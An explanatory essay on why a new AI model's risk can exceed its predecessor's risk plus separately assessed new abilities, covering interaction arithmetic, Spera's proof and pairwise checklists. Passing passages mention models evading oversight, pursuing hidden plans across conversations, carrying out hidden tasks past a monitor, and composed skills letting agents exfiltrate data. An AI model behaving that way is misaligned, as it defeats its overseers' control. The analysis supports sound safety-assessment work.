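# Non-additive risk when a new AI model combines old and new capabilities

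## The claim that a new model's risk is the old risk plus the new abilities

AI developers release their models in series, and each new model usually keeps most of the previous one's abilities and adds others. Before a release, the developer assesses whether the model could contribute to serious harm, such as a large cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. The developer can shorten this assessment for a successor by starting from the earlier model's risk, which it has already accepted, assessing each new ability separately, and adding the results. Whether the total is right depends on what the old and new abilities can do together.

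In an invented example, a company tests a model and finds that it is good at spotting flaws in software, including flaws an attacker could use, but poor at working alone. After about half an hour it loses track of the task, repeats steps that have already failed, and needs a person to correct it. A break-in at a large firm takes days, because the attacker has to map the network, find a flaw, write code that exploits it, and move from one machine to the next, all without being noticed. The testers reason that anyone able to steer the model through all that would already be a skilled attacker, so the model adds little danger, and the company releases it.

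Some months later the company has a new model that finds flaws exactly as well as the old one but can work unattended for two days. The testers try the new ability on data cleaning and software maintenance and see nothing alarming. They write that flaw-finding is unchanged and already accepted, that long unattended work did no harm in the tests, and that the new model is therefore about as safe as the old one.

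But the company accepted flaw-finding in the old model only because that model could not work alone. The successor can, so the reason for the earlier decision no longer holds.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the model in September 2026, makes the same distinction in its two tiers of cyber risk. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known attack techniques but still depends on human input to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model runs operations entirely on its own and also develops new methods of attack. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but noted that it was getting closer to Tier 2 as it completed more tasks autonomously. A Tier 1 rating therefore depends partly on what a model cannot yet do without help.

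### The terms

Risk has two parts, the likelihood of a harm and its severity. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Assessors estimate both parts in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because the data for exact probabilities rarely exist. A developer then needs to decide what level of risk is too high. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative threshold of at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people.

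A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues divide it into the objective, the arguments that the system meets it, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Their sketch rests on an inability argument, which is that the system is safe enough because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The company in the invented case argued this way about its first model, as did much of the field at the time. In 2024 AISI, the British government's AI safety institute, wrote that existing models lacked the capabilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, and that arguments from capability tests were therefore enough.

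An inability argument holds only for a limited time. Buhl and colleagues include a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and in the scaffold (the software around a model that lets it act over many steps), and another for extra training. Once improvements use up those margins, the developer has to prepare a new case.

The predecessor is the earlier, already assessed model that the developer compares with the new one. It can come from a different product line. Claude Opus 5 was an upgrade to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 bases its risk argument on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, a model from a different line that was more capable overall.

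A capability is something a model can do when it tries or when someone asks it to, such as finding a software flaw or planning a week's work. Knowledge of a field counts as a capability here, though Wisakanto and colleagues list it separately. An affordance is something people give a model to act with, such as tools, accounts, computing power or permissions. A propensity is something a model tends to do. For example, two models may be equally able to deceive a user while only one does it often.

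The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, lists sources of risk under all three of these headings. Autonomy appears twice, as a capability (the ability to operate autonomously) and as an affordance (the degree of autonomy that human overseers allow). So the company in the invented case might have produced much the same change without training a new model, by giving the old one a better scaffold and interrupting it less.

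A pathway is a sequence of steps by which a model could contribute to a particular harm. In an example from Wisakanto and colleagues, a model uses advanced reasoning to exploit a security flaw, which disrupts critical infrastructure and in turn harms society. Most pathways have a bottleneck, a step so difficult that it keeps the whole pathway unlikely. For the first model in the invented case, the bottleneck was staying on task for days.

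A safeguard is a measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use or restricting who has access. The same model can be released with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, are one model under two names. Fable is open to everyone, and one system screens all its traffic for signs of cyber activity. That system passes what it flags to a second model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. An assessor therefore has to know which version and safeguards a risk estimate describes.

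### What the additive claim assumes

The additive claim is that a new model's risk equals its predecessor's risk plus the risk of each added ability, assessed separately. New affordances, such as access to a web browser or a company's email account, also count as additions because they give the model new ways to act.

Adding risks in this way is fairly common in risk assessment. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for estimating and monitoring an AI system's risk, splits the total into three terms, for the data, the hardware and the model. It includes the effects of interactions between those components in the three terms, so the total can still be correct. The additive claim doesn't allow this adjustment, because the developer has already set the old risk in the predecessor's assessment and the new risks in separate tests.

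The sum is correct only if three assumptions are true, and a developer can easily make the claim without writing any of them down.

- The old risk stays the same when the developer adds abilities. Flaw-finding has to contribute exactly as much danger in a model that can work for two days as in one that lasts half an hour. Safeguards come under this as well: a monitor that caught the old model's misuse has to catch the new model's misuse just as often.
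- Testers can assess each new ability alone. Two days of unattended data cleaning have to tell them what they need to know about two days of unattended work in general. They also have to know which abilities are new, which is harder than it sounds. As Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out, developers do not engineer a model's capabilities line by line but discover them after training.
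- No combination of abilities creates a pathway of its own. Every route to harm that the new model opens has to be one that the predecessor already had or one that a single new ability provides.

These assumptions can fail separately. A new ability might help a model evade an old monitor, which raises the old risk without creating a new route to harm. Skill with tools might be impossible to measure properly in a model that has no tools, whatever the combination would do.

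### Why developers want such a claim

Part of the reason is how often new models are released. Anthropic published *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) on 9 June and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. In between, it released Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The releases were three to about seven weeks apart.

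Assessments are hard to fit into gaps that short. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations, including the time to design or adapt a test, debug it, run it and analyse the results. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days. METR's (2026) published observations on the next model in the line are dated 23 September, and that model came out on 9 November. Some of the work also needs experts who are in short supply. To test Mythos 5.1 on biology and chemistry, Anthropic used panels of outside specialists. It also ran an exercise in which five PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to work out a defence against an engineered crop disease.

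Repeating all this for a model that has barely changed would be wasteful, and developers do not always do it. Anthropic may omit the most laborious studies for models that do not advance the frontier of capabilities, because it considers the results unlikely to change the assessment. These include uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

Much of the evidence about a predecessor may still apply to a new model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers all the company's models as of mid-July, and the system card for each later model sets out what has changed since. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls one such update "a Delta", meaning a difference. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reviewed each claim in the August argument about misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. In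 one test, Mythos 5.1 was better than the earlier Mythos Preview at carrying out hidden tasks. Anthropic weighed this against a stronger monitoring model it had since introduced, and kept the overall rating at "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 also draws on an earlier model's assessment in its verdict on biological weapons. It places Opus 5.5 below the threshold for help with novel weapons because the model had not overcome several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below it.

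Regulators accept some such reasoning, and the European code lightens certain duties for a model "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Lee and colleagues give a reason besides speed for comparing a new system with an old one. Many AI systems have no agreed standard of correct behaviour to test against, so their developers fall back on showing that a system is no worse than some baseline.

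A developer can reuse evidence without accepting the additive claim. Anthropic ran a wide range of tests on Mythos 5.1 as a whole, covering old and new abilities together. A developer who relies on the additive claim would keep the old assessment unchanged and assess only the new abilities.

### Three ways in which abilities combine

The European code defines a source of risk as a factor that might give rise to it "alone or in combination with other factors". Wisakanto and colleagues are more specific. As part of a wider search for hazards, they ask assessors to consider whether two aspects of a system, such as a capability and an affordance, could together enable a new pathway, amplify an existing risk, or change the kind of risk.

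An experiment with "skills", add-on packages that equip an AI agent for particular tasks, shows that combining abilities can enable something new. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) reports how often attacks succeeded when an agent had one skill, the other, or both. With a single skill, the rate stayed below 2 percent on all nine models tested. With both skills, in the condition labelled neutral, it rose to 91.5 percent on DeepSeek-V4 and 48.1 percent on GPT-5.5 but remained zero on Claude Opus 4.5. The same pair of skills can apparently be dangerous in one model and harmless in another. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that if a forbidden goal requires two capabilities at once, two agents with one each can reach it together but not separately.

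One ability can amplify the risk from another without creating a new pathway to harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the example of persistence, which may extend the consequences of autonomy. Suppose an agent that can act without approval sometimes deletes the wrong records. If it runs for weeks instead of an hour, the same fault can keep destroying records until somebody notices.

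Combining properties can change the kind of risk. One example is a threat that Anthropic tracks under the heading of autonomy. It involves systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals on their own and hide what they are doing. The worry with heavy reliance alone is unchecked mistakes, and with access alone it is leaks or misuse by an outsider. When a system has all three properties, the worry is that it could itself take actions that irreversibly raise the odds of a later catastrophe. Only the third property is a capability. The other two come from the system's users, who can complete the combination after release without any further training of the model.

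The boundaries between these kinds of combination are not sharp. In the invented case, an assessor who treats "a skilled attacker with a model's help" and "a model working alone" as separate pathways will say that autonomy enabled a new pathway. An assessor who treats both as one pathway, a break-in at a large firm, will say that autonomy amplified an existing risk.

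## When risks add, multiply or overlap

Suppose a break-in like the one in the invented case has two steps. The model has to find a usable flaw, which it does with probability p, and then complete the operation unattended, which it does with probability q. The predecessor has p = 0.5 and q = 0.02. If the steps are independent, its attempts succeed with probability p × q, or 1 percent. This time the successor is better at both steps, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.6.

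| Model | p | q | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1% |
| Better flaw-finding only | 0.9 | 0.02 | 1.8% |
| Better unattended work only | 0.5 | 0.6 | 30% |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.6 | 54% |

Taken alone, better flaw-finding adds 0.8 percentage points and better unattended work adds 29, so the additive claim predicts a total of 1 + 0.8 + 29 = 30.8 percent. The true figure is 54 percent. The missing 23.2 points are the interaction. With A for better flaw-finding and B for better unattended work, the general formula is:

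interaction = R(AB) − R(A) − R(B) + R(0)

R(0) is the predecessor's risk, R(A) and R(B) are its risks with one ability added, and R(AB) is its risk with both. In the example, the interaction is 54 − 1.8 − 30 + 1 = 23.2. The formula adds R(0) back because R(A) and R(B) each include it, so subtracting both removes it twice. The additive claim gives the right total when the interaction is zero. It understates the risk when the interaction is positive and overstates it when the interaction is negative.

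When two independent steps must both succeed, the interaction equals the rise in p multiplied by the rise in q, here 0.4 × 0.58, so it is small if either ability has barely changed. If p had risen only to 0.52, the additive claim would have given about 30 percent, close to the true 31.2 percent.

The gap between predicted and actual risk can grow quickly in longer chains. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that several moderate abilities may be enough for effective action when combined in a suitable workflow. If an attack has five independent steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 3.1 percent of the time. Raising any one step's chance to 80 percent adds about 1.9 percentage points. Adding up the separate gains for all five steps predicts a 12.5 percent chance of success, but the actual chance with all five raised is 32.8 percent.

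The factors that determine expected harm multiply too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes risk models that estimate AI's effect on the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the harm done. Expected harm per year is roughly the number of attackers, times the attacks each makes per year, times the overall chance that an attack succeeds, times the harm per successful attack. If a new AI model doubled all four factors, expected harm would be sixteen times as high. Someone who assessed each factor separately and added up the four increases would estimate only five times the old harm.

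### When the steps are not independent

The figure of 54 percent holds only if success at the first step does not change the probability of success at the second. Steps often share a cause, however. A firm that is slow to patch its software is probably also slow to notice an intruder, so the model tends to find flaws at the same firms where it can complete the attack. This positive correlation makes the attack more likely than p × q. The correlation could also be negative, for instance if firms with many flaws know about them and watch their networks more closely.

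The size of the interaction depends on the correlation between the two steps as well as on p and q. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the chance that both steps succeed can be anywhere from 50 to 60 percent. With better unattended work alone, it can be anywhere from 10 to 50 percent. If the steps succeed together as often as possible in all four versions of the model, the interaction falls to 10 points. If they succeed together as rarely as possible, it rises to 40.

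*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) compares several ways of combining the probabilities of separate steps. Fault trees and attack trees show the causes of an incident clearly but handle shared causes less well. Attack graphs, which trace the routes an intruder could take, often require strong independence assumptions. The methodology therefore uses Bayesian networks, in which the probability of each event depends on the events linked to it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also represents its attack scenarios as Bayesian networks.

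Someone still has to supply the probabilities. Engineers can calculate how often a power grid will fail from the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers, but Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a neural network can't be broken down into components like these.

### Separate harms, alternative routes and thresholds

Many pairs of abilities do not form a chain. Suppose one new ability matters only for fraud and another only for break-ins. If the first raises expected losses by $2 million a year and the second by $3 million, together they raise them by $5 million, and the additive claim is correct. It remains correct even if the two kinds of attack tend to happen in the same year, but not if one harm contributes to the other, as when a break-in exposes customer records that a fraudster can use.

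Two abilities can also offer alternative routes to the same harm. An intruder might enter a system through a software flaw or by tricking an employee out of a password. Suppose the predecessor has neither ability, and in the new model one gives the first route a 0.3 chance of working and the other gives the second a 0.4 chance. Adding these gives 0.7, which double-counts the cases where both routes would work. If the routes are independent, both fail with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the chance that at least one works is 0.58. The interaction is −0.12, so the additive claim overestimates the risk here, which is the safer error.

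Even if each route is unlikely to lead to harm, the overall risk can be large when there are very many routes. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* gives the formula 1 − (1 − r)^N for the chance that at least one of N routes leads to harm, where r is the average chance for each. With a thousand routes and a chance of 0.1 percent each, the result is 63 percent. The number of routes can rise quickly as a model gains skills, because the number of possible sequences of k skills can grow in proportion to the kth power of the number of skills. The formula is only an approximation, since real routes are not independent of one another.

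The additive claim is least accurate when there are thresholds. Suppose a break-in requires at least 40 hours of unattended work and the ability to find a kind of flaw that the predecessor cannot find. R(0), R(A) and R(B) are all zero because neither ability is enough alone. With both, the attack might succeed half the time. Under the additive claim, the risk would still be zero, so the interaction is the entire risk. The skill experiment in *Benign in Isolation* came close to this pattern. The average success rate was 0 percent with neither skill, 0 percent with one alone, 1.4 percent with the other alone, and 33.6 percent with both, an interaction of 32.2 points.

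Some harms occur only when three elements are present together. *Unsafe Only in Combination* describes attacks on AI agents that use an untrusted message, a private database and a tool that can send data out. If an attack needs all three, every pair is harmless and every pairwise interaction is zero, so an assessor who checks only pairs will find no risk. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they study how causes of disease combine, and *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* extends the additive approach to more than two causes.

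### How increments depend on order

Increments add up to the right total if the assessor measures each one with the earlier ones already in place. In the break-in example, the predecessor's risk is 1 percent. Better flaw-finding adds 0.8 points, and better unattended work then adds 52.2, for a total of 54 percent. In the opposite order, unattended work adds 29 points and flaw-finding then adds 24, which gives the same total. The additive claim is wrong because it combines the 0.8 from the first order with the 29 from the second, and both figures were measured without the other improvement in place.

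When risk is measured correctly, an ability no longer has a fixed risk of its own. Better flaw-finding adds 0.8 points or 24, depending on what else the model can do. Averaging over the two orders in which the abilities can be added gives 12.4 points for flaw-finding and 40.6 for unattended work, but this is only a convention for dividing up the total. Any breakdown of a rise in harm by cause requires such a convention. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, for example, breaks down the increase in harm by risk factor.

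If a developer first releases a model that is better at finding flaws, a careful assessor correctly reports that the improvement adds 0.8 percentage points of risk, and the release goes ahead. The next model is better at unattended work, and the risk rises by 52.2 points. The earlier report now understates how much flaw-finding contributes, because removing that improvement would cut the risk from 54 percent to 30.

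### Differences and ratios

The example shows no interaction, however, when the risks are compared as ratios. Better flaw-finding multiplies the predecessor's risk by 1.8, better unattended work multiplies it by 30, and the two together multiply it by 54, which is exactly 1.8 × 30.

VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, set out how epidemiologists handle this. Additive interaction uses the formula given earlier. Multiplicative interaction compares the ratio for both factors together with the product of the two separate ratios. The two measures can even point in opposite directions, as in the tutorial's data on lung cancer:

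| | No asbestos exposure | Asbestos exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | 0.11% | 0.67% |
| Smoker | 0.95% | 4.50% |

If the separate effects of smoking and asbestos simply added, people exposed to both would have a risk of 1.51 percent. Their actual risk is 4.5 percent, which is 2.99 percentage points higher, so the additive interaction is positive. Smoking alone multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1. If these effects multiplied, exposure to both would raise the risk more than 50 times. It actually raises the risk about 41 times, so the multiplicative interaction is negative.

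VanderWeele and Knol also note that if both factors affect the outcome, they must interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. A developer's claim that two abilities do not interact therefore means very little unless the developer names the scale.

A release decision needs the additive scale because it depends on how much harm the release is likely to cause. The threshold that Buhl and colleagues suggest, for example, is an absolute probability per year. The tutorial shows how ratios can mislead when there are only 100 doses of a drug. The drug raises the cure rate from 2 to 5 percent in one group of patients and from 4 to 9 percent in another. The ratio is higher in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but giving the doses to that group would cure three additional people, while giving them to the second group would cure five.

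Another case in the tutorial is closer to the developer's situation. People with a mutation called factor V Leiden have about seven times the usual risk of a blood clot in a vein. Oral contraceptives multiply that risk by roughly the same factor whether or not a woman has the mutation. The mutation still matters when she decides whether to take them, because the same ratio applied to a risk seven times as high means many more clots. Likewise, better flaw-finding multiplies the risk of a break-in by 1.8 in either model, which adds 0.8 points in the predecessor and 24 in a model that can work unattended.

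Many epidemiologists now favour the additive scale for decisions. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) report a recent preference for it, partly because it matters for public health whatever the underlying biology. Thompson and Zhao (2020), in *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity*, quote the 2007 STROBE reporting guidelines, which describe a consensus in favour of absolute risks for public health and clinical decisions. Practice has been slower to change. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies in leading journals, only one of which reported a measure of additive interaction. They attribute this to convenience, since standard software produces the multiplicative measure automatically.

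Ratios are still useful when independent steps form a chain, because multiplying them gives the right answer, while adding the separate increments does not. Assessors who estimate risk in orders of magnitude can add the orders instead. In the threshold case, the predecessor's risk is zero, so there is no ratio to calculate. For separate harms, multiplying the ratios overstates the total. Assessors therefore have to know how the abilities combine before choosing a method of calculation.

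### Spera's proof

*Safety is Non-Compositional*, a March 2026 paper by Cosimo Spera of the company Minerva CQ, treats the threshold case formally. It represents each capability as a node and adds rules by which some capabilities produce others. A rule applies only when all its inputs are present. In one example, an automated travel agent can work out the best price only once it has the customer's profile, the available flights and the available hotels.

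The closure of a set of capabilities is everything a system can reach from that set. To compute it, an assessor starts with the capabilities the system has, applies every rule whose inputs are all present, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. The travel agent starts with two capabilities, understanding a request and looking up the customer's profile. After five rounds, it has all twelve capabilities in the example, including booking flights and offering a discounted package. Spera marks some capabilities as forbidden and counts a set as safe if its closure contains none of them.

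The counterexample has three nodes, u1, u2 and f, of which f is forbidden. Its one rule is that u1 and u2 together produce f. The sets {u1} and {u2} are each safe because the rule needs both inputs, but their union is unsafe because it produces f. If every rule had a single input, the union of two safe sets would always be safe, since anything reachable from the union would be reachable from one of the two sets.

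The paper presents this as a result about two agents that combine their capabilities, but the proof works for any two sets. Let u1 be the ability to find flaws, u2 the ability to work unattended for days, and f a break-in without a skilled attacker. The predecessor has u1, and the developer adds u2. Showing that each capability is safe alone does not establish whether the successor, which has both, is safe. That depends on whether a rule connects u1 and u2 to f.

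A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set of capabilities that becomes safe if it loses any one member. In the counterexample, the only minimal unsafe set that does not contain f consists of u1 and u2. A system is unsafe exactly when its capabilities include a minimal unsafe set. If the predecessor was safe, any minimal unsafe set in the successor must contain at least one new capability, so an assessor with a complete list of minimal unsafe sets can skip those made up only of old capabilities.

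A developer can also reuse an earlier calculation. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) translates the model into Datalog, a database query language, and shows how to update earlier results after a change without recomputing everything. This is a sound way to build on a predecessor's assessment because the update accounts for combinations of the new ability with all the old ones.

Computing a closure is fast, taking time proportional to the size of the system of rules. Spera also says that deciding whether any capability at all emerges from a combination is P-complete, but the proof supports this only for the narrower question of whether one particular capability is reachable. P-complete problems can be solved in reasonable time, but computer scientists believe that splitting them into parts and working on the parts at once cannot speed them up much in general. The narrower question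 still matters here, because a developer who tests each ability separately is trying to split it up.

An assessor can check whether a given set is minimal unsafe by computing the closure of the whole set and then the closure with each member removed in turn. For a set of ten capabilities, this takes eleven quick calculations. Both papers state that the check is coNP-complete, which would probably make it impractical for large sets, but this cannot be right unless P = NP, a possibility that most computer scientists reject. Listing every minimal unsafe set may still be impractical because there can be too many. If a harm has 20 steps and either of two abilities can supply each step, there are more than a million minimal unsafe sets.

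The counterexample in *Safety is Non-Compositional* refutes one of the paper's own theorems, which would support the additive claim if it were true. The theorem states that the gains from adding capabilities diminish, so two additions together could never gain more than the sum of what each gains alone. In the counterexample, a system that starts with nothing gains one capability from adding u1 or u2 alone, but three from adding both. The counterexample does not rely on any of the paper's theorems, and a reader can check it by hand.

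### How common joint dependencies are

Spera also counted joint dependencies, which are steps that need two or more capabilities at once, in 900 recorded sequences of tool use by AI agents. They appeared in 42.6 percent of the sequences overall, 47.4 percent of those in a public collection called ToolBench and 36.5 percent of those in another, TaskBench. The same team processed both collections with the same method, and its planned repetition of the analysis on two more collections was still pending.

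The figure shows that tasks often require several capabilities together, as the counterexample requires. It does not measure how often the result is harmful. For example, a travel agent that needs both flights and hotels to find the best price has a joint dependency but is harmless.

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) scanned 1,520 agent skills from a public registry for ten risky combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over a network. They found 651 skills that contained none of the ten. Those skills form 211,575 possible pairs, and in 22 percent of the pairs the two skills together completed at least one risky combination. But the researchers estimate that only about 18 percent of the scanner's hits were real risks, based on a sample checked by a human reviewer with help from two language models. If this rate also applies to whole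 pairs, about 4 percent of all pairs, or some 8,600, are risky.

A combination of capabilities can make an agent able to cause harm, but the risk also depends on the agent's propensity to do so, which is another factor in the product. Wang and colleagues asked six models to download and run a program, and varied which skills the models had. The models complied most often with no skills installed, in 17 of 18 trials, compared with 11 of 18 when they had a pair that completed the risky combination. In separate trials of a similar request, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the commands to download and run the program, Claude Opus 4.7 usually stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* includes propensity by defining the risk of a route as the chance that the agent takes it multiplied by the chance that it then leads to harm.

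Spera's core model does not represent propensity, and it treats each capability as either present or absent. In the break-in example, the predecessor can already do both steps to some degree. An assessor who counts an ability as present when its probability is at least 0.5 will register the jump in unattended work from 0.02 to 0.6, but will miss the improvement in flaw-finding from 0.5 to 0.9, which adds 24 percentage points to the final risk. *Capability Safety as Datalog* also notes that adding a capability in this model can make a safe system unsafe but never the reverse. In practice, a model that gets better at recognising malicious requests might become safer.

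Spera acknowledges that the counterexample is deliberately minimal, and that security specialists have known for decades that people can combine permissions to gain access they should not have. The paper adds a method for working through the consequences of the rules. According to a footnote, a provisional patent covers the method, so there is a commercial interest behind it.

The method also depends on someone having listed the right rules. A closure contains exactly what follows from the listed rules. If nobody has recorded that a model able to find flaws and work unattended could carry out a break-in, the calculation will classify the successor as safe.

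## Listing what has changed and finding the combinations to check

An assessor can check only the combinations that someone has thought to write down, so the first step is to list everything that differs between the new model and its predecessor. The assessor can then count the combinations that include a change and go through the pairs one by one. Larger combinations are too numerous to go through individually, so the assessor finds them by working backward from possible harms.

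### Listing the differences

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains a usable checklist. This is the same European code that defines a source of risk as a factor acting "alone or in combination with other factors". An appendix lists 37 possible sources:

| Kind of source | Number | What the list contains |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 14 | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; serious infringement of fundamental rights; manipulation and deception; autonomous operation; learning new tasks; long-range planning; reasoning about itself; evading oversight; self-replication and self-improvement; automating AI research; handling several media; using tools; controlling physical systems |
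| Propensities | 10 | Misalignment with human intent; misalignment with human values; using abilities harmfully; making things up; discriminatory bias; unreliability; lawlessness; seeking power or resisting changes to its goals; colluding with other AI systems; conflict or poor coordination with them |
| Affordances and other sources | 13 | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems; scalability; release strategy; level of human oversight; removable guardrails; exposure to theft of the model; weak infrastructure security; number of users; balance between attackers and defenders; vulnerable surroundings; lack of transparency; interactions with other AI systems; unsuitable uses |

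For each item, the assessor records its state in the predecessor and in the new model, with evidence for both. An entry of "unchanged" needs evidence too, because training can improve an ability that nobody set out to improve. The assessor also lists changes to safeguards, as well as unchanged safeguards, because a new ability can weaken them.

Several items describe a model's surroundings, such as how many people use it or how well its potential victims can defend themselves. These can change while the model stays the same. The European Commission also wants developers to consider, as far as they can foresee, what software others will build the model into and how much computing power it will have when it runs. The list needs a separate column for each available version.

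Suppose a company sells an assistant that can search the web and describe photographs. It correctly identifies where a photograph was taken only 5 percent of the time, and it forgets everything when a conversation ends. Its successor reads photographs much better and gets the location right half the time. It also remembers conversations for months, and business customers can run 10,000 copies at once, up from only a few.

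The improved reading of photographs belongs under "handling several media" and the extra copies under "scalability". Memory has no entry of its own on the European Commission's list, which the Commission calls non-exhaustive. The taxonomy that Wisakanto and colleagues use can help fill this gap, because it has entries for "episodic knowledge", or memory of particular events, and "persistence of intent".

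The assessor should treat photo reading as a new ability if it has crossed the level at which somebody could use it to do harm, even if the company describes the change as an improvement to an old feature. That level depends on the consequences of a failure. Someone who can easily check each answer can use an ability that works 5 percent of the time, because the probability that at least one of fifty independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92 percent. A stalker with a single photograph usually can't rely on repeated attempts, since asking again tends to produce the same wrong answer. A success rate of 5 percent was nearly useless to the stalker, but 50 percent is enough to act on, so locating photographs goes on the list as new. Instead of only "improved", the entry needs to give the old score, the new score and the level that matters for the use in question.

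Abilities that did not improve can also matter. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to consider harm from competence, from incompetence, and from mixtures of the two. In one example, a system is good at reasoning and planning but bad at understanding side effects, so it competently carries out an unsafe plan. If a new model plans much better than its predecessor but judges consequences no better, the assessor should note the widening gap between these abilities.

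### Counting the combinations

Fourteen capabilities make 91 pairs and 364 triples. If two capabilities have changed, pairing each with the 12 unchanged ones gives 24 pairs, and the two changed ones form one more. That leaves 25 pairs to check and, by the same reasoning, 144 triples.

Affordances and propensities can combine with capabilities too, and including them makes the numbers much larger:

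| Items on the list | Changed | Pairs containing a change | Triples containing a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 capabilities | 2 | 25 of 91 | 144 of 364 |
| All 37 sources | 2 | 71 of 666 | 1,225 of 7,770 |
| All 37 sources and memory | 3 | 108 of 703 | 1,891 of 8,436 |

The last row describes the photo-reading assistant. At 15 minutes each, the 108 pairs would take one assessor 27 hours. The 1,891 triples would take about 12 working weeks, which is longer than any gap between Anthropic's releases from June to November 2026. A developer therefore has time to check every pair but not every triple.

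An assessor can safely skip the unchanged combinations only if someone checked them for the predecessor. If the earlier assessment examined abilities only one at a time, the assessor has to start with every pair.

The counts depend on how finely the list divides capabilities. "Offensive cyber capabilities" is a single item, but it covers different skills, such as finding a flaw and moving unnoticed through a network. An assessor who leaves these in one item will never check them as a pair. Splitting the item into five skills would raise the number of capabilities to 18 and the number of pairs to 153. The taxonomy of Wisakanto and colleagues has ten broad groups, which make 45 pairs, and within them about 60 narrower aspects, which make around 1,800. The number of pairs therefore measures how much checking there is to do, not how dangerous the model is.

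A sensible compromise is to split the capabilities that have changed into narrower ones and leave the rest broad. For the photo-reading assistant, "handling several media" might become locating photographs, recognising objects and reading handwriting, while "controlling physical systems" can stay as it is.

### Going through the pairs

Wisakanto and colleagues call this step aspect interaction analysis. An aspect is a capability, an area of knowledge, an affordance, or a part of life where harm could occur, such as privacy or national infrastructure. For each pair of aspects, the assessor looks for the three effects described earlier: a new pathway, an amplified risk, or a different kind of risk.

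Their spreadsheet workbook has a matrix for finding interactions. The assessor takes one aspect and checks it against each of the others. If the assessor finds a meaningful interaction, they open a new scenario, explain the mechanism, and record how it changes the estimates of severity and likelihood. Severity has six levels. Likelihood has nine, most of them a factor of ten or more apart.

For the photo-reading assistant, some of the entries might look like this:

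- **Locating photographs and running 10,000 copies.** Finding one person from a holiday snap is a danger to that person. Doing the same for everyone in a city who posts pictures is mass surveillance, so the kind of risk changes.
- **Memory and evading oversight.** A model that remembers could continue a hidden plan from one conversation to the next. The predecessor could not, so this is a new pathway.
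- **Unreliability and running 10,000 copies.** If the model misreads a certain medicine label, every copy will probably misread it in the same way. The fault is an old one, and the number of copies amplifies it.
- **Reading photographs and controlling physical systems.** No version on offer has access to physical systems, so there is no interaction at present.

The last entry is worth keeping because it includes a reason, so if a customer later connects the model to a machine, the assessor can see at once which conclusion no longer holds.

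Wisakanto and colleagues advise against going through every combination of three or more aspects. They recommend that assessors instead draw on catalogues of known threats and on threats they think up themselves. In their example, advanced logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system could together allow sophisticated attack planning that would be impossible if any one of the three were missing. They offer this as an illustration and did not test it on a model. If the example is right, an assessor who checked only the pairs would miss the sophisticated attack planning.

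Real triples may be easier to spot. Reasoning and security knowledge already make a model more useful to an attacker who has his own access, so that pair would probably raise some concern. An assessor can take each pair that raised concern and ask what third item would make it worse. If 10 of the 108 pairs raised concern, the assessor would have at most 360 triples to consider instead of 1,891. This method still misses any triple whose pairs all look harmless.

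The framework also has a technique called bottleneck analysis, which uses "bottleneck" in a different sense. The assessor raises one aspect to its highest plausible level, holds the others fixed, and asks what harm becomes possible. For a successor model, the result depends heavily on the level at which the others are fixed. Raising photo location shows a risk to individuals when customers can run only a few copies, and to whole populations when they can run 10,000. An assessor who holds everything else at the predecessor's level repeats the mistake in the additive claim.

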